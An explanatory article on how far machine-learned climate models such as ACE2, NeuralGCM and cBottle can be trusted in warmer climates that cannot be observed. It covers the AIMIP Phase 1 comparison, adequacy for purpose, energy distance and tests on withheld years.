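# Trusting machine-learned scientific predictions before they can be checked: climate models and beyond

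## What a machine-learned climate model is, and why its projections cannot yet be checked

A machine-learned climate model simulates the atmosphere using a neural network trained on past data in place of some or all of the physical equations in a conventional climate model. Google, NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several university groups have built such models in the past few years. Most of them reproduce the climate of recent decades well with a small fraction of the usual computing power, and many researchers want to apply them to climates that nobody has observed.

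It is much less clear whether machine-learned models are reliable in a warmer climate. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with GFDL-CM4, a conventional model from a US government laboratory. Most of the eight came closer than GFDL-CM4 to the average climate of recent decades, though the comparison favours them somewhat because they were trained on the dataset used for scoring. The modelling groups then ran their models again with the whole sea surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer, and three of the eight predicted that the land would cool. Physics-based models predict that the land would warm more than the sea, and Henn and colleagues call the cooling implausible. But nobody can refute it with a measurement, because no such ocean exists.

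### Physics-based models, forcings and ERA5

A physics-based model represents the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid and steps the equations for air motion and heat forward in time. Clouds, rain and radiation involve processes that the grid cannot resolve, so modellers approximate them with formulas that they tune, largely by hand, to match historical data. The model produces decades of simulated weather, step by step. Climate is the statistics of that weather, such as the average July temperature of a place or how often tropical storms reach it. These models need so much computing power that historically only scientists with access to supercomputers could run them, as Henn (2026) notes in *Introducing AIMIP*.

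In climate science, a forcing is an input that drives the simulated atmosphere from outside, such as sunlight or the concentration of carbon dioxide. Sea surface temperature is also a forcing when the model has no ocean and the modeller supplies the temperatures, as in the comparison above. In the real world, the air also warms and cools the sea.

A neural network needs a complete record to learn from, but weather stations and satellites have uneven coverage and their measurements contain errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fills the gaps by reanalysis. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2020), the centre runs a short forecast with a weather model, blends it with the observations for that time, and starts the next forecast from the blended state. It repeats this cycle over decades of observations, using the same version of the model. Most machine-learned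 climate models learn from ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, which provides hourly maps on a 31-kilometre grid with an estimate of their uncertainty, according to *The ERA5 global reanalysis*.

ERA5 is a reconstruction that comes partly from a physics-based model. Where observations are sparse, more of the map comes from that model's forecast. Henn and colleagues use ERA5 as ground truth, the observed outcome used to score a prediction. They concede that observations poorly constrain its rainfall and some of its climate trends, so a model could match those parts of ERA5 exactly and still be wrong about the atmosphere.

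### Three ways to learn an atmosphere

Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, use the word emulator for a machine-learned model that learns from data to reproduce the behaviour of a physics-based model or of a reanalysis. The most direct design copies the stepping. ACE2, the second version of the Ai2 Climate Emulator, advances the whole atmosphere six hours at a time. Let x(t) stand for the state of the atmosphere at time t (temperature, humidity and wind in eight layers, plus several surface quantities) and F(t) for the forcings. The network computes

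x(t + 6 hours) = f( x(t), F(t) )

and then takes its own output as the input for the next step. The function f has 450 million adjustable numbers, called weights, and contains no equation of motion. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, report a speed of about 1,500 simulated years per day, for roughly one seven-hundredth of the energy that a physics-based model of the same horizontal resolution needs.

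*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that keeps more of the physics. It solves the equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network instead of hand-tuned formulas to supply the effects of clouds, radiation and rain within each vertical column of air. Earlier hybrids mostly used networks that were trained on their own and then inserted into the solver, where the combination was liable to drift or become unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a solver that lets a computer trace how a small change in any of the network's weights alters the forecast hundreds of steps later, so they could train the network while it interacted with the equations.

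The generative design does not step forward in time. *Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, cBottle, which takes the month's sea surface temperatures, the time of year and the hour of the day, and refines random noise into one plausible weather map for those conditions. To stand in for a simulation of 1940 to 2021, the NVIDIA team generated an independent map for every hour. Errors cannot accumulate from one map to the next, so the model cannot drift, but the weather at noon also does not develop from the weather at eleven. For the comparison with other models, the team correlated the noise in time to make the sequence smoother, though Henn and colleagues caution that this should not be expected to produce correct atmospheric dynamics.

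### Training on hours, running for decades

Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's output lies from the data. For ACE2 the loss is, in outline,

L = Σ w · mean[ ( (predicted − actual) / s )² ]

where the sum runs over all the output variables and over two successive steps, s puts each variable on a comparable scale, and w lets the developers give some variables more weight. Two steps make twelve hours. NeuralGCM trains on somewhat longer stretches, which Kochkov and colleagues lengthened gradually from six hours to as much as five days.

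Simulating the climate from October 1978 to the end of 2024 takes a rollout, a long sequence of more than 67,000 six-hour steps in which each step starts from the output of the one before. Researchers want averages, trends and frequencies from the rollout, but the training loss includes none of these.

Training directly on climate statistics would take too much computation, according to Henn and colleagues, because the statistics emerge only from a very large number of weather states, and the training procedure would have to simulate them all for every adjustment to the model. There are also too few examples, since the years 1979 to 2014 contain about 52,600 six-hour steps to learn from but only one 36-year climate. Developers therefore train on the six-hour steps and hope that accurate climate statistics follow, as they do in a physics-based model, where the climate also results from the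 steps rather than being programmed in.

Kochkov and colleagues say it is disputed whether learning short-term weather is an effective way to get small-scale processes right for climate, though they regard their own simulations as strong evidence that it is. They also expect that other training methods will be necessary for processes that matter to climate but barely affect the weather of the next few days. Their example is cloud feedback, in which warming changes the clouds and the changed clouds then increase or reduce the warming. An error in this feedback could add almost nothing to a training loss that covers hours or days and still spoil the long-term projections that people build climate models to make.

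Besides minimizing the loss, Watt-Meyer and colleagues save successive versions of ACE2 during training, run each in an ensemble of eight five-year simulations, and keep the version whose long-term averages are closest to the reference data. This helps with slow drifts and persistent errors. But the simulated years come from the historical record, so neither the loss nor the selection measures how well a version responds to a climate outside that record. They therefore do not expect ACE2, with its 80 years of training data, to simulate properly the response to a doubling of carbon dioxide.

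### How ground truth can be missing

A ten-day weather forecast can be checked against observations within ten days. Kochkov and colleagues could score their model on 732 forecasts from 2020, two for each day. With that much feedback, a developer can quickly tell whether a change improved the model. A projection for 2080 can't be scored until 2080, long after the model has gone out of use. Even then the score will be hard to interpret, because the projection assumes a course of emissions that the world may not have followed. Doug McNeall, who leads the science of data-driven climate modelling at the UK Met Office, draws the same contrast in Tandon's *Experts* (2026), a collection of interviews for the publication Carbon Brief. He says that developers of AI weather models can test them quickly and rigorously against abundant observations, while useful climate projections concern conditions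 outside the observational record.

Observations will eventually show how accurate a projection was, but they can never provide a ground truth for the experiment with a uniformly warmed ocean. The real ocean does not warm by the same amount everywhere at once, and nobody can make it do so or hold its temperature fixed while carbon dioxide rises. Scientists run such experiments in models to separate influences that have risen together in the historical record. Henn and colleagues say that the warmed-ocean experiment has no definitive ground truth, and they use physics-based models to get an idea of what a plausible answer looks like.

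Rarity is a different obstacle. A rare event may already have happened somewhere, or may happen tomorrow, but measuring its frequency takes many events. If each year is an independent draw from an unchanging climate, a flood that strikes a given place once in a thousand years on average has about a 4.5 per cent chance of occurring there at all between 1979 and 2024. Even if it did occur, a planner could hardly tell from one flood whether the true rate is one in a thousand years or one in two hundred.

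Machine-learned models are attractive for this problem because they can produce far more simulated weather than any physics-based model. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) links their speed to their growing adoption for risk analysis and the prediction of extremes. cBottle can also generate rare events on request. The user marks places on a map, and a classifier that Brenowitz and colleagues trained on historical storms steers the model towards weather with tropical cyclones there. They think the resulting cyclones look physically credible. They also found that a user can steer the model towards a cyclone on the equator, a request they call unphysical, although the model impedes it somewhat. Even a credible-looking storm is no evidence of how often such storms occur.

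Practical use is still limited. Of the 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by mid-June 2026, Schmidt and colleagues found two that had used it to produce new knowledge in a concrete application. Some uses also face more than one obstacle. An engineer who wants the once-in-a-thousand-years rainfall of 2080 needs a frequency that nobody has measured, in a climate that does not exist yet.

### The design of AIMIP Phase 1

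The warmed-ocean experiment is part of the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Climate scientists have long compared physics-based models by giving them all the same task and requiring output in the same format. AIMIP copies the design of the first coordinated project of this kind, which dates from 1989 and compared atmosphere models. Six groups submitted eight models to AIMIP's first phase, including at least one of each type described above.

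| Model | Group | Design |
|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Ai2 | Emulator with six-hour steps |
| ArchesWeather | ArchesWeather group | Emulator that steps daily averages |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather group | The same, with random sampling added |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Generative sampler of weather maps |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Emulator with six-hour steps |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Generative emulator with one-month steps |
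| NeuralGCM | Google Research | Hybrid |
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | The same hybrid with finer output |

The protocol allows training on ERA5 for 1979 to 2014 only. Developers withhold the years 2015 to 2024 from training so that they can test on them. The exception is DLESyM, whose developers submitted an existing version trained on data up to the middle of 2016, which includes the first year and a half of the withheld years. Each model then simulates October 1978 to December 2024 in one continuous run. The organisers supply the observed monthly sea surface temperature and sea ice, so the test concerns only the atmosphere. The physics-based comparison is a single GFDL-CM4 run that ends in 2014.

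Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of the inputs because of earlier trouble with overfitting. Its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network can use it to tell the date and to link particular concentrations with particular events, such as the major El Niños (episodes of unusual warmth in the tropical Pacific). The network will then score well on the training years without having learned anything about how carbon dioxide affects the atmosphere.

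Although carbon dioxide has been warming the planet, a good model should be able to reproduce the historical rise in global air temperature without it as an input, because the sea temperatures contain the necessary information. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) points out that physics-based models reproduce the rise from the observed warming of the ocean even when the modellers hold carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level. However, the exclusion means that none of the eight models, as submitted, can be used to study the effect of carbon dioxide itself. Henn and colleagues also acknowledge that, because sea temperature rose along with greenhouse gases, a network can still absorb effects of the gases through that correlation, whether or not the sea caused them.

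Each group had to submit five runs, because weather is chaotic and two runs of one model under the same forcing will differ. This internal variability makes a single run a poor guide to what the model predicts. The organisers say that a robust estimate of the response to a forcing may need more than five runs.

Finally, the groups repeated the simulation twice, adding 2 K and then 4 K to the original sea surface temperature everywhere (a difference of one kelvin equals one degree Celsius). These runs lie outside the training regime because the training data contain no such conditions. In the protocol, the organisers warn that users should expect large errors or instability, and that a model's performance here may not indicate how useful it is near the historical climate. That caution is fair for someone who wants the statistics of present-day storms, but it does not do much to reassure anyone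 who wants a projection.

### Confirmation without verification

Long before machine-learned climate models existed, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean "establish as true", which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is fixed and known. A model of groundwater or the atmosphere is open because its inputs are incompletely known, its grid averages away detail, and the observations used to test it rest on assumptions of their own.

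Agreement with data does not prove that a model is right. Suppose someone says "if it rains tomorrow, I will stay home", and the next day you find them at home. You cannot conclude that it is raining. Inferring that a model is right because its predictions came true is the same fallacy, since a different model might have predicted the same thing, and two errors within one model may cancel without anybody noticing. Oreskes and colleagues also object to fitting a model to one part of a record, testing it on the other part and calling the test verification. They say modellers nearly always keep adjusting the model after the test, which makes the test part of the fitting.

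The argument is sound, but it proves little about machine learning in particular. As Oreskes and colleagues say themselves, it applies to every scientific hypothesis, and so to GFDL-CM4 as much as to ACE2. Their alternative to verification, which is confirmation, is more useful for comparing the two. Observations can confirm a model to varying degrees. The more numerous and diverse the observations that agree with it, the more probable it is that the ideas behind the model are not flawed. The equations of motion in a physics-based model are supported by evidence from far outside the climate record, even if its tuned formulas are not. An emulator's weights are supported only by the data used to fit them and whatever tests the emulator has passed since. Forty-six years of ERA5 contain an enormous number of observations, but nearly all of them describe the same climate.

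## Stating the prediction and measuring how far it lies from the training data

Whether forty-six years of training data from one climate are enough depends on what the model will be used for. The claim that a model "works in a warmer climate" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the variable, the region, the time scale, the forcing and the tolerable error. An example is the claim that, with the sea surface 2 K warmer everywhere, the model predicts the ten-year average of July air temperature over Spain to within half a degree. Changing any of these can change whether the claim holds, since a model that gets the ten-year average right may still get the hottest afternoon badly wrong.

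### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker applied this way of thinking to climate models in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) and worked out the details in *Model Evaluation* (2020). The later paper starts from the work of Oreskes and colleagues but disagrees with their view that observations can confirm a model. Parker argues that a model is usually the wrong thing to confirm, because its makers know from the outset that some of its assumptions are false. Someone who believes that a good fit has confirmed the model will also trust its other results, even though the fit may have no bearing on them. Parker argues that evaluators should instead test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

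Parker calls a model adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. The second sense is the one that matters to anyone who relies on a projection. A type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the thing modelled. In Parker's example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether a storm surge will exceed hazardous levels in the next 48 hours, and the circumstances include working computers and a climate like today's. Running the same model for 2080 is a different type of use, and its record so far may be little evidence of its adequacy for that use.

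Climate scientists already judge physics-based models this way. Some models in CMIP6, the sixth round of an international climate model comparison, implied much more future warming than decades of earlier research had suggested. According to the conference talk *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not for some other variables.

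The direct way to test a model's adequacy is to try it in a sample of the type of use it is meant for. This is impossible for projections, since at most one of the emission scenarios will happen. Evaluators can only test the model indirectly, by seeing how it performs in another situation and judging how much the differences between the two situations matter. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for comprehensive and independent evaluation*, therefore call agreement with past observations necessary but insufficient.

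Joel Katzav, another philosopher, objects that the view demands too much. He doubts that anyone can establish whether a climate model predicts long-term change to within a stated margin, and proposes asking only whether its results are "real possibilities", roughly things we have no good reason to rule out. Parker answers that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to assess. That seems right, but a real possibility tells us less than a prediction to within a stated margin, and a machine-learned model can produce results that aren't even real possibilities. Physics gives good reason to rule out the results of the three AIMIP models whose land cooled over a warmer ocean.

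Other critics worry that this view means blaming a faithful model for its user's mistakes, or treating convenience as equal to accuracy. Parker replies to the first worry that the verdict applies only to that use of the model, and that the remedy may be a better method rather than a better model. On the second, Parker grants that a slow or opaque model can stop scientists from reaching their goal just as an inaccurate one can, but this doesn't mean that speed makes up for inaccuracy.

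Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose may stop being a good tool for evaluation when one group produces data and another uses them. Wallis's case comes from research on microbes, but a similar gap separates the developers who publish an emulator from the planners who download it. The developers cannot vouch that the emulator suits a purpose nobody has told them about, so the planners have to state their purpose.

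### How a climate can lie outside the training data

The clearest case is a value beyond the observed range. Training fits a very flexible function to data, but the data don't constrain that function beyond the last data point, so two networks with the same loss can give different answers there. Predictions between data points are much safer. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) describe a version of ACE2 trained on simulations coupled to a simplified ocean, with carbon dioxide at one, two and four times its recent level. It accurately reproduced the climate at three times that level. But Clark and colleagues do not expect it to handle the sea temperatures of the historical record, because the sea was cooler early in that record than in any climate the network was trained on.

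Familiar values can also occur in new combinations. When carbon dioxide quadruples abruptly, the ocean takes years to warm, and much of the atmosphere's response occurs only as the ocean warms. The same version of ACE2 was trained on quadrupled carbon dioxide only with a warm ocean. In the abrupt experiment, its simulated atmosphere jumped almost at once to the fully warmed state while the ocean was still cool. Checking each input separately would not have detected the problem, because only the combination was new.

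A little algebra shows why the training data cannot prevent this. Suppose that land temperature y depends on sea temperature s and carbon dioxide c, and that in the training data s and c always rise together, so that s = c in suitable units. Three rules then fit the data equally well:

y = s,  y = c,  y = 2c − s

If the sea warms by one unit and carbon dioxide stays the same, the rules predict one unit of warming, no change, and one unit of cooling, respectively. Clark and colleagues attribute the failures of two versions of ACE2 to this kind of correlation between inputs. One of those versions predicted that the land would cool when the sea warmed by 4 K. Their remedy is to add training simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide vary independently.

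A warmer climate can also bring familiar events to new places. If a city has its first 40-degree day, the network does not have to extrapolate in temperature, because the record already contains such days elsewhere. But it does need to have learned a rule that holds everywhere, and training does little to favor one. As long as each kind of event stays in its own region, a rule tied to the region scores just as well. Some networks even receive their location as an input. For example, the ClimSim benchmark, discussed below, supplies the sine and cosine of latitude. One way to look for this weakness is to train a model on the middle latitudes and test it in the tropics. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) lists this test among those still to be done.

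### Energy distance

A number for the distance makes it possible to compare one test with another. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, mainly use the energy distance, which compares two whole distributions and not just their averages:

ED(F, G) = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are independent random draws from the training data F, Y and Y′ are independent random draws from the new data G, E is the average over many draws, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two states. The formula doubles the average distance between a training state and a new state, then subtracts the average distance between two training states and the average distance between two new states. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

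Suppose the training data contain July temperatures of 14 and 16 degrees and the new climate has 17 and 19. The four gaps between the groups are 3, 5, 1 and 3 degrees, and their average is 3. Two random draws from the training data are equally likely to be equal or 2 degrees apart, so the average gap within that group is 1. The average gap within the new climate is also 1. The energy distance is therefore 2·3 − 1 − 1 = 4.

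With two variables, the energy distance also detects new combinations of their values. Each state is a pair (sea temperature, carbon dioxide), with 0 for low and 1 for high. The training data contain (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the new data contain (0, 1) and (1, 0). For either variable alone, the energy distance is zero because both groups contain one low and one high value. For the pairs, every gap between a training state and a new state is 1, and the average gap within each group is √2/2, so the energy distance is 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

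Stanley-Clamp and colleagues applied the measure to ERA5, using monthly global averages of temperature, rainfall, moisture and the height of a pressure level in the middle atmosphere. They compared 1979–1988 with each later period up to 2025. To test whether chance could explain each distance, they pooled the months of the two periods, split them at random many times, and counted how often a random split produced a distance at least as large as the real one. This happened less often for later periods. The climate has therefore already shifted measurably within the record, though a statistically clear shift may be too small to make a model's predictions worse.

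### Error and distance in the ClimSim study

The same team then asked whether error grows with distance. They used ClimSim, a benchmark drawn from a ten-year simulation of an unchanging climate. Networks trained on it learn how clouds and other small-scale processes affect each column of air, which is the part a hybrid model learns from data. The team trained every combination of seven network designs, four regions and four seasons three times, from different random starting points, which produced 336 models. Testing each model on the three seasons it had not seen gave 1,008 results.

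Some seasons are harder to predict than others, whatever the model has learned. To allow for this, the team divided the error of a network trained on season i and tested on season j by the error of the same design trained on season j itself:

relative error = error(trained on i, tested on j) / error(trained on j, tested on j)

A value of 1 means that the change of season did not increase the error. The relative error rose with energy distance in every region, for every design and for every group of output variables. The correlation between distance and the logarithm of the relative error ranged from 0.45 to 0.57 across the regions. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that distance accounts for, which is between a fifth and a third. Distance is therefore a useful warning, but it is a poor predictor of how large the error will be in a given case.

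In one exception, networks trained to predict radiation on data from December to February did better on March to May than on September to November, even though the spring months were farther from the training data. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trace this mainly to the heat radiation that reaches the ground from the air, which depends on temperature and humidity. In those variables, spring was closer to winter than autumn was. A distance measured over all variables can differ from the distance in the few that matter to the prediction, which is another reason to name the predicted variable first.

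In other cases the relative error fell below 1. Networks trained on September to November predicted changes in summer cloud better than networks trained on summer, because the autumn data covered nearly the whole summer range as well as conditions outside it. Energy distance is the same in both directions, but training on a wide range of conditions and predicting a narrow one is easier than the reverse.

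### Whether a change of season can stand in for climate change

Seasons are attractive for testing because the data already exist and the physical laws are the same in January and July. Climate scientists have long used the seasonal cycle to narrow estimates of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used ERA5 to check directly whether a change of season can stand in for a change of climate. They took 200 variants of a simple network that predicts monthly rainfall from three other variables and trained each one twice, first on the cooler season and then, separately, on 1979–1988. They tested the first version on the warmer season and the second on 2019–2025. Variants that handled the change of season better also tended to handle the change of decade better, and the relationship was statistically significant in three of four regions. In the fourth,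 recent climate change had been too weak to separate good variants from bad ones.

This is decent evidence that the season test can rank designs for one task, over the warming that has already occurred. It provides little evidence of how large the errors will be at 2 or 4 K. The test also assumes that only the inputs shift, while the rule connecting inputs to outputs stays the same. If carbon dioxide rises and the network does not receive it as an input, the same temperature and humidity will correspond to different radiation, so the rule changes in a way that no season in an unchanging climate can reproduce.

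The test also differs from practice in its training data. The networks that failed in the ClimSim study were trained on only one season. A climate emulator in actual use is trained on all four, so a mild winter may resemble an ordinary spring in its training data. The failure shows that these designs do not learn season-independent rules from a narrow range of data, which is worrying, but it does not measure how an emulator trained on the whole year would perform in 2080.

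### Contamination

A test on a future scenario can be contaminated, although it seems to avoid these problems. Physics-based models have simulated the rest of the century many times, and a developer can test an emulator by having it reproduce one of those simulations. But emulators are often trained on such simulations. Contamination means that the training data already included the test scenario or something close to it, so the emulator can pass by recalling or interpolating.

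Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, began with a standard test of this kind, in which networks are trained on historical simulations and three future scenarios, SSP1-2.6, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5, and then scored on SSP2-4.5. The last number in each name is roughly the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, so the test scenario lies between the training scenarios. The team then held out the other scenarios in turn. For U-Net, a fairly simple network, the error rose by 27 to 69 per cent on the two outermost scenarios and fell by 11 to 25 per cent on SSP3-7.0, which lies inside the range. Interpolation would produce that pattern, but the error of another network, ConvLSTM, changed by less than 5 per cent on every scenario. The largest increase, 137 per cent, was for ClimaX on SSP1-2.6. ClimaX is a foundation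 model, a large network trained on a broad body of data so that others can adapt it to specific tasks.

### ClimaX and simpler networks under unseen scenarios

In a March 2026 study, Navarro and colleagues excluded every future scenario from training. They trained three neural networks (U-Net, ConvLSTM and ClimaX) to predict monthly maps of temperature and rainfall from four inputs (carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot), using only simulations of 1850 to 2014 from two physics-based models. They then tested the networks on 2015 to 2023, the low-emission scenario SSP1-2.6 and the high-emission scenario SSP5-8.5. Each percentage is the increase in a network's error over its error on a random tenth of the historical data, which the team had withheld from training. The increases for rainfall were as follows, with ranges covering the two physics-based models.

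| Test | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | 1.59–2.31% | 0.43–1.92% | 2.83–5.18% |
| SSP1-2.6 | 3.05–4.18% | 1.88–3.77% | 3.99–4.76% |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.72–7.15% | 3.53–6.74% | 6.85–8.44% |

Rainfall errors rose in every case, and rose most under the highest emissions. Temperature errors rose by up to 8.18 per cent for ClimaX but fell slightly for the two simpler networks. Navarro and colleagues suggest that steady warming may be easier to reproduce than the ups and downs of the earlier record. Their percentage, unlike the ratio in the ClimSim study, does not correct for the difficulty of the test, so the fall does not mean that the simpler networks are better at predicting the future than the past.

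ClimaX had the largest relative increase in error, 8.44 per cent, but its absolute error, which rose from 0.793 to 0.860, was the lowest throughout. The small increase is not reassuring, because the error was already high. Errors in the study ran from about 0.8 to 1.1, even on the historical data, while well-tuned emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. The networks had learned so little that they had little accuracy to lose. An emulator whose error doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 would have degraded by 100 per cent and still be far more accurate than any of them.

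Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found the same conflict when comparing ways to predict radiation at the ground. A physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy from season to season, but a plain neural network was more accurate in every season they tested, even though its accuracy fell faster. Absolute error is therefore the better guide when choosing a model for conditions like those tested. The rate of degradation matters when the model will be used farther from its training data than any test, because a model whose error grows fast enough will eventually lose its advantage.

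Even this study could not rule out contamination entirely. ClimaX's original developers had trained it on historical simulations from the CMIP6 archive, so its training data already included output from physics-based models like those it had to imitate. Navarro and colleagues say its scores may therefore be optimistic.

### Carbon dioxide as a calendar

A network can also memorise the past even when no future data has leaked into its training. AIMIP's organisers left out carbon dioxide to avoid this kind of overfitting, because a network can infer the date from the gas's steady rise. A value of about 363 parts per million, for example, points to 1997, when a major El Niño was under way, and a network can link that value to the year's weather without learning how the warm Pacific produced it.

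Using the carbon dioxide concentration as a calendar fails as soon as the training years end, because every later concentration is higher than any in the training data, even if the weather has barely changed. It can also produce wrong predictions in an experiment that combines an old concentration with a different ocean state, which is one reason to test networks with carbon dioxide held fixed.

AIMIP's organisers withheld aerosols as well as carbon dioxide, according to *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026). *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) reports that, because carbon dioxide was excluded, the warmed-ocean runs had to serve as the project's test of future climates. Withholding these inputs probably makes recall harder but not impossible. A large enough network could in principle still recognise the map of sea temperatures, because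 no two months have had exactly the same one.

Giving a model the date can also improve its predictions. *Machine-Learning Emulation of Satellite Greenhouse Gas Retrievals* (2026) tested emulators that estimate carbon dioxide and methane from satellite measurements. Their accuracy generally fell as the test period moved away from the training period, but adding the time of observation as an input greatly improved the methane estimates from linear and neural-network models. A likely reason is that methane has been rising, so the date helps predict its level for as long as the trend continues. We can't assume the trend will continue when projecting a different course of emissions.

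## Testing on withheld years and withheld extremes

Developers can also test a model on real weather by withholding part of the record from training and comparing the model's predictions for that part with ERA5, which serves as the ground truth. How much confidence a good score justifies depends mostly on which part they withheld.

Withholding random days makes the test too easy. The weather on 15 July usually resembles the weather on 14 July, so a network trained on one day already has most of the answer for the next. Withholding random years is better, but 2003 had much the same climate as 2002 and 2004. If people want to use the model for a warmer climate, its developers should withhold the latest and warmest years, so that the test also requires predictions for a climate warmer than the training data. Similarly, they should withhold the strongest storms if people want to use the model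 to predict them.

Withholding the latest years keeps the most useful data out of training. Developers can retrain on the whole record before releasing the model, but then nobody has tested the released version.

### The pull towards the training climate

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested two machine-learned weather models on the five winters from December 2020 to February 2025: NVIDIA's FourCastNet, trained on ERA5 up to 2015, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, trained up to 2017. A weather model starts each forecast from observed atmospheric conditions, so its input already reflects today's warmer climate. Even so, both models forecast land temperatures that were too low. FourCastNet's average error was −0.35 K two days ahead and −0.45 K nine days ahead, while Pangu-Weather's was −0.26 K and −0.07 K at the same lead times. The forecast temperatures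 resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, and in the eastern United States those of 20 to 25 years earlier.

The error was largest in hot weather. In nine-day forecasts, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's temperatures were 0.91 K too cold on average, while the coldest tenth had hardly any error. States that would fall in the coldest tenth of recent temperatures are two to three times as common in the training data as states that would fall in the hottest tenth. Landsberg and Barnes therefore suggest that the models pull their forecasts towards the average of their training data.

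The evidence for a pull towards the old climate is weaker for Pangu-Weather than for FourCastNet. Such a pull should grow with the length of the forecast, but Pangu-Weather's average error shrank between the second day and the ninth. Both models also started from the US weather service's analysis of the atmosphere rather than from ERA5, so some of the early error may come from differences between the two datasets.

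Landsberg and Barnes also ran ACE2 from 1940 to 2020 and examined 1996 to 2010, which its developers had withheld from training. Its winters over land were 0.35 K too cold and again resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. This is more surprising than the result for the weather models, because ACE2 received the carbon dioxide concentration as an input and was trained on most of the years from 2011 to 2022. It therefore had to fill a gap between colder and warmer years, which should be easier than predicting a climate warmer than any in the data. The error was largest over North America, Europe and Russia, where the climate had changed most, and on the coldest days, which have warmed faster than the hottest ones.

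A model that is too cold in warm years may be drifting back to its training climate, or it may simply be too cold everywhere. Running it in a climate colder than its training data separates the two explanations, because a model that drifts back should then become too warm. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, had already done this with three weather models, including ECMWF's AIFS and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. They started a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The table gives the approximate error in global average temperature that built up over the ten days.

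| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 K | about 0 | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

AIFS is too warm in the cold year and too cold in the warm one, as expected. Pangu-Weather cools in every climate, so only its extra 0.4 K of cooling in 2049 suggests a bias towards past climate. GraphCast's land was too cold in 2049 and its tropical oceans were too warm, but the two errors cancelled, which made its average look perfect.

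Rackow and colleagues emphasised that the typical forecast error in 2049 was about the same size as in 2023. That is a success for weather forecasting, but it is less reassuring for climate, where an error of 0.4 K matters and a simulation runs for decades. Ten-day forecasts cannot show where such a drift would stop. The 2049 forecasts also started from a physics-based simulation and were checked against it, so only the results for 1955 and 2023 come from tests against the observed record.

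### The AIMIP models after 2014

AIMIP's withheld years, 2015 to 2024, were also warmer than its training period. The models received observed sea temperatures as input, and the test was whether they would reproduce the warming of the air over sea and land in ERA5. Henn and colleagues found that NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models followed the extra warming more closely than ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5. The test was slightly easier for DLESyM, which had trained on some of the withheld years.

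According to *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, the average land temperature of 2015 to 2024, relative to the 1980s and 1990s, was 0.85 to 1.1 K lower in ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 than in ERA5. These models missed about as much warming as the land in ERA5 underwent between 1981 and 2014, which was 0.96 K.

The faults in ACE2.1 and MD-1.5 were already visible in the training years, when ACE2.1 barely warmed the land and MD-1.5 cooled it slightly. The withheld years were needed to find the fault in cBottle, whose land temperatures followed ERA5 closely up to 2014 and then fell back towards their long-term average. After 2014 cBottle also stopped matching the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator that recurs roughly every two years. The correlation between its winds and the real ones was 0.98 from 1980 to 2014 and −0.1 afterwards. Sea temperatures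 do not drive this oscillation, so cBottle probably got the earlier timing right by identifying individual months from their sea temperature maps.

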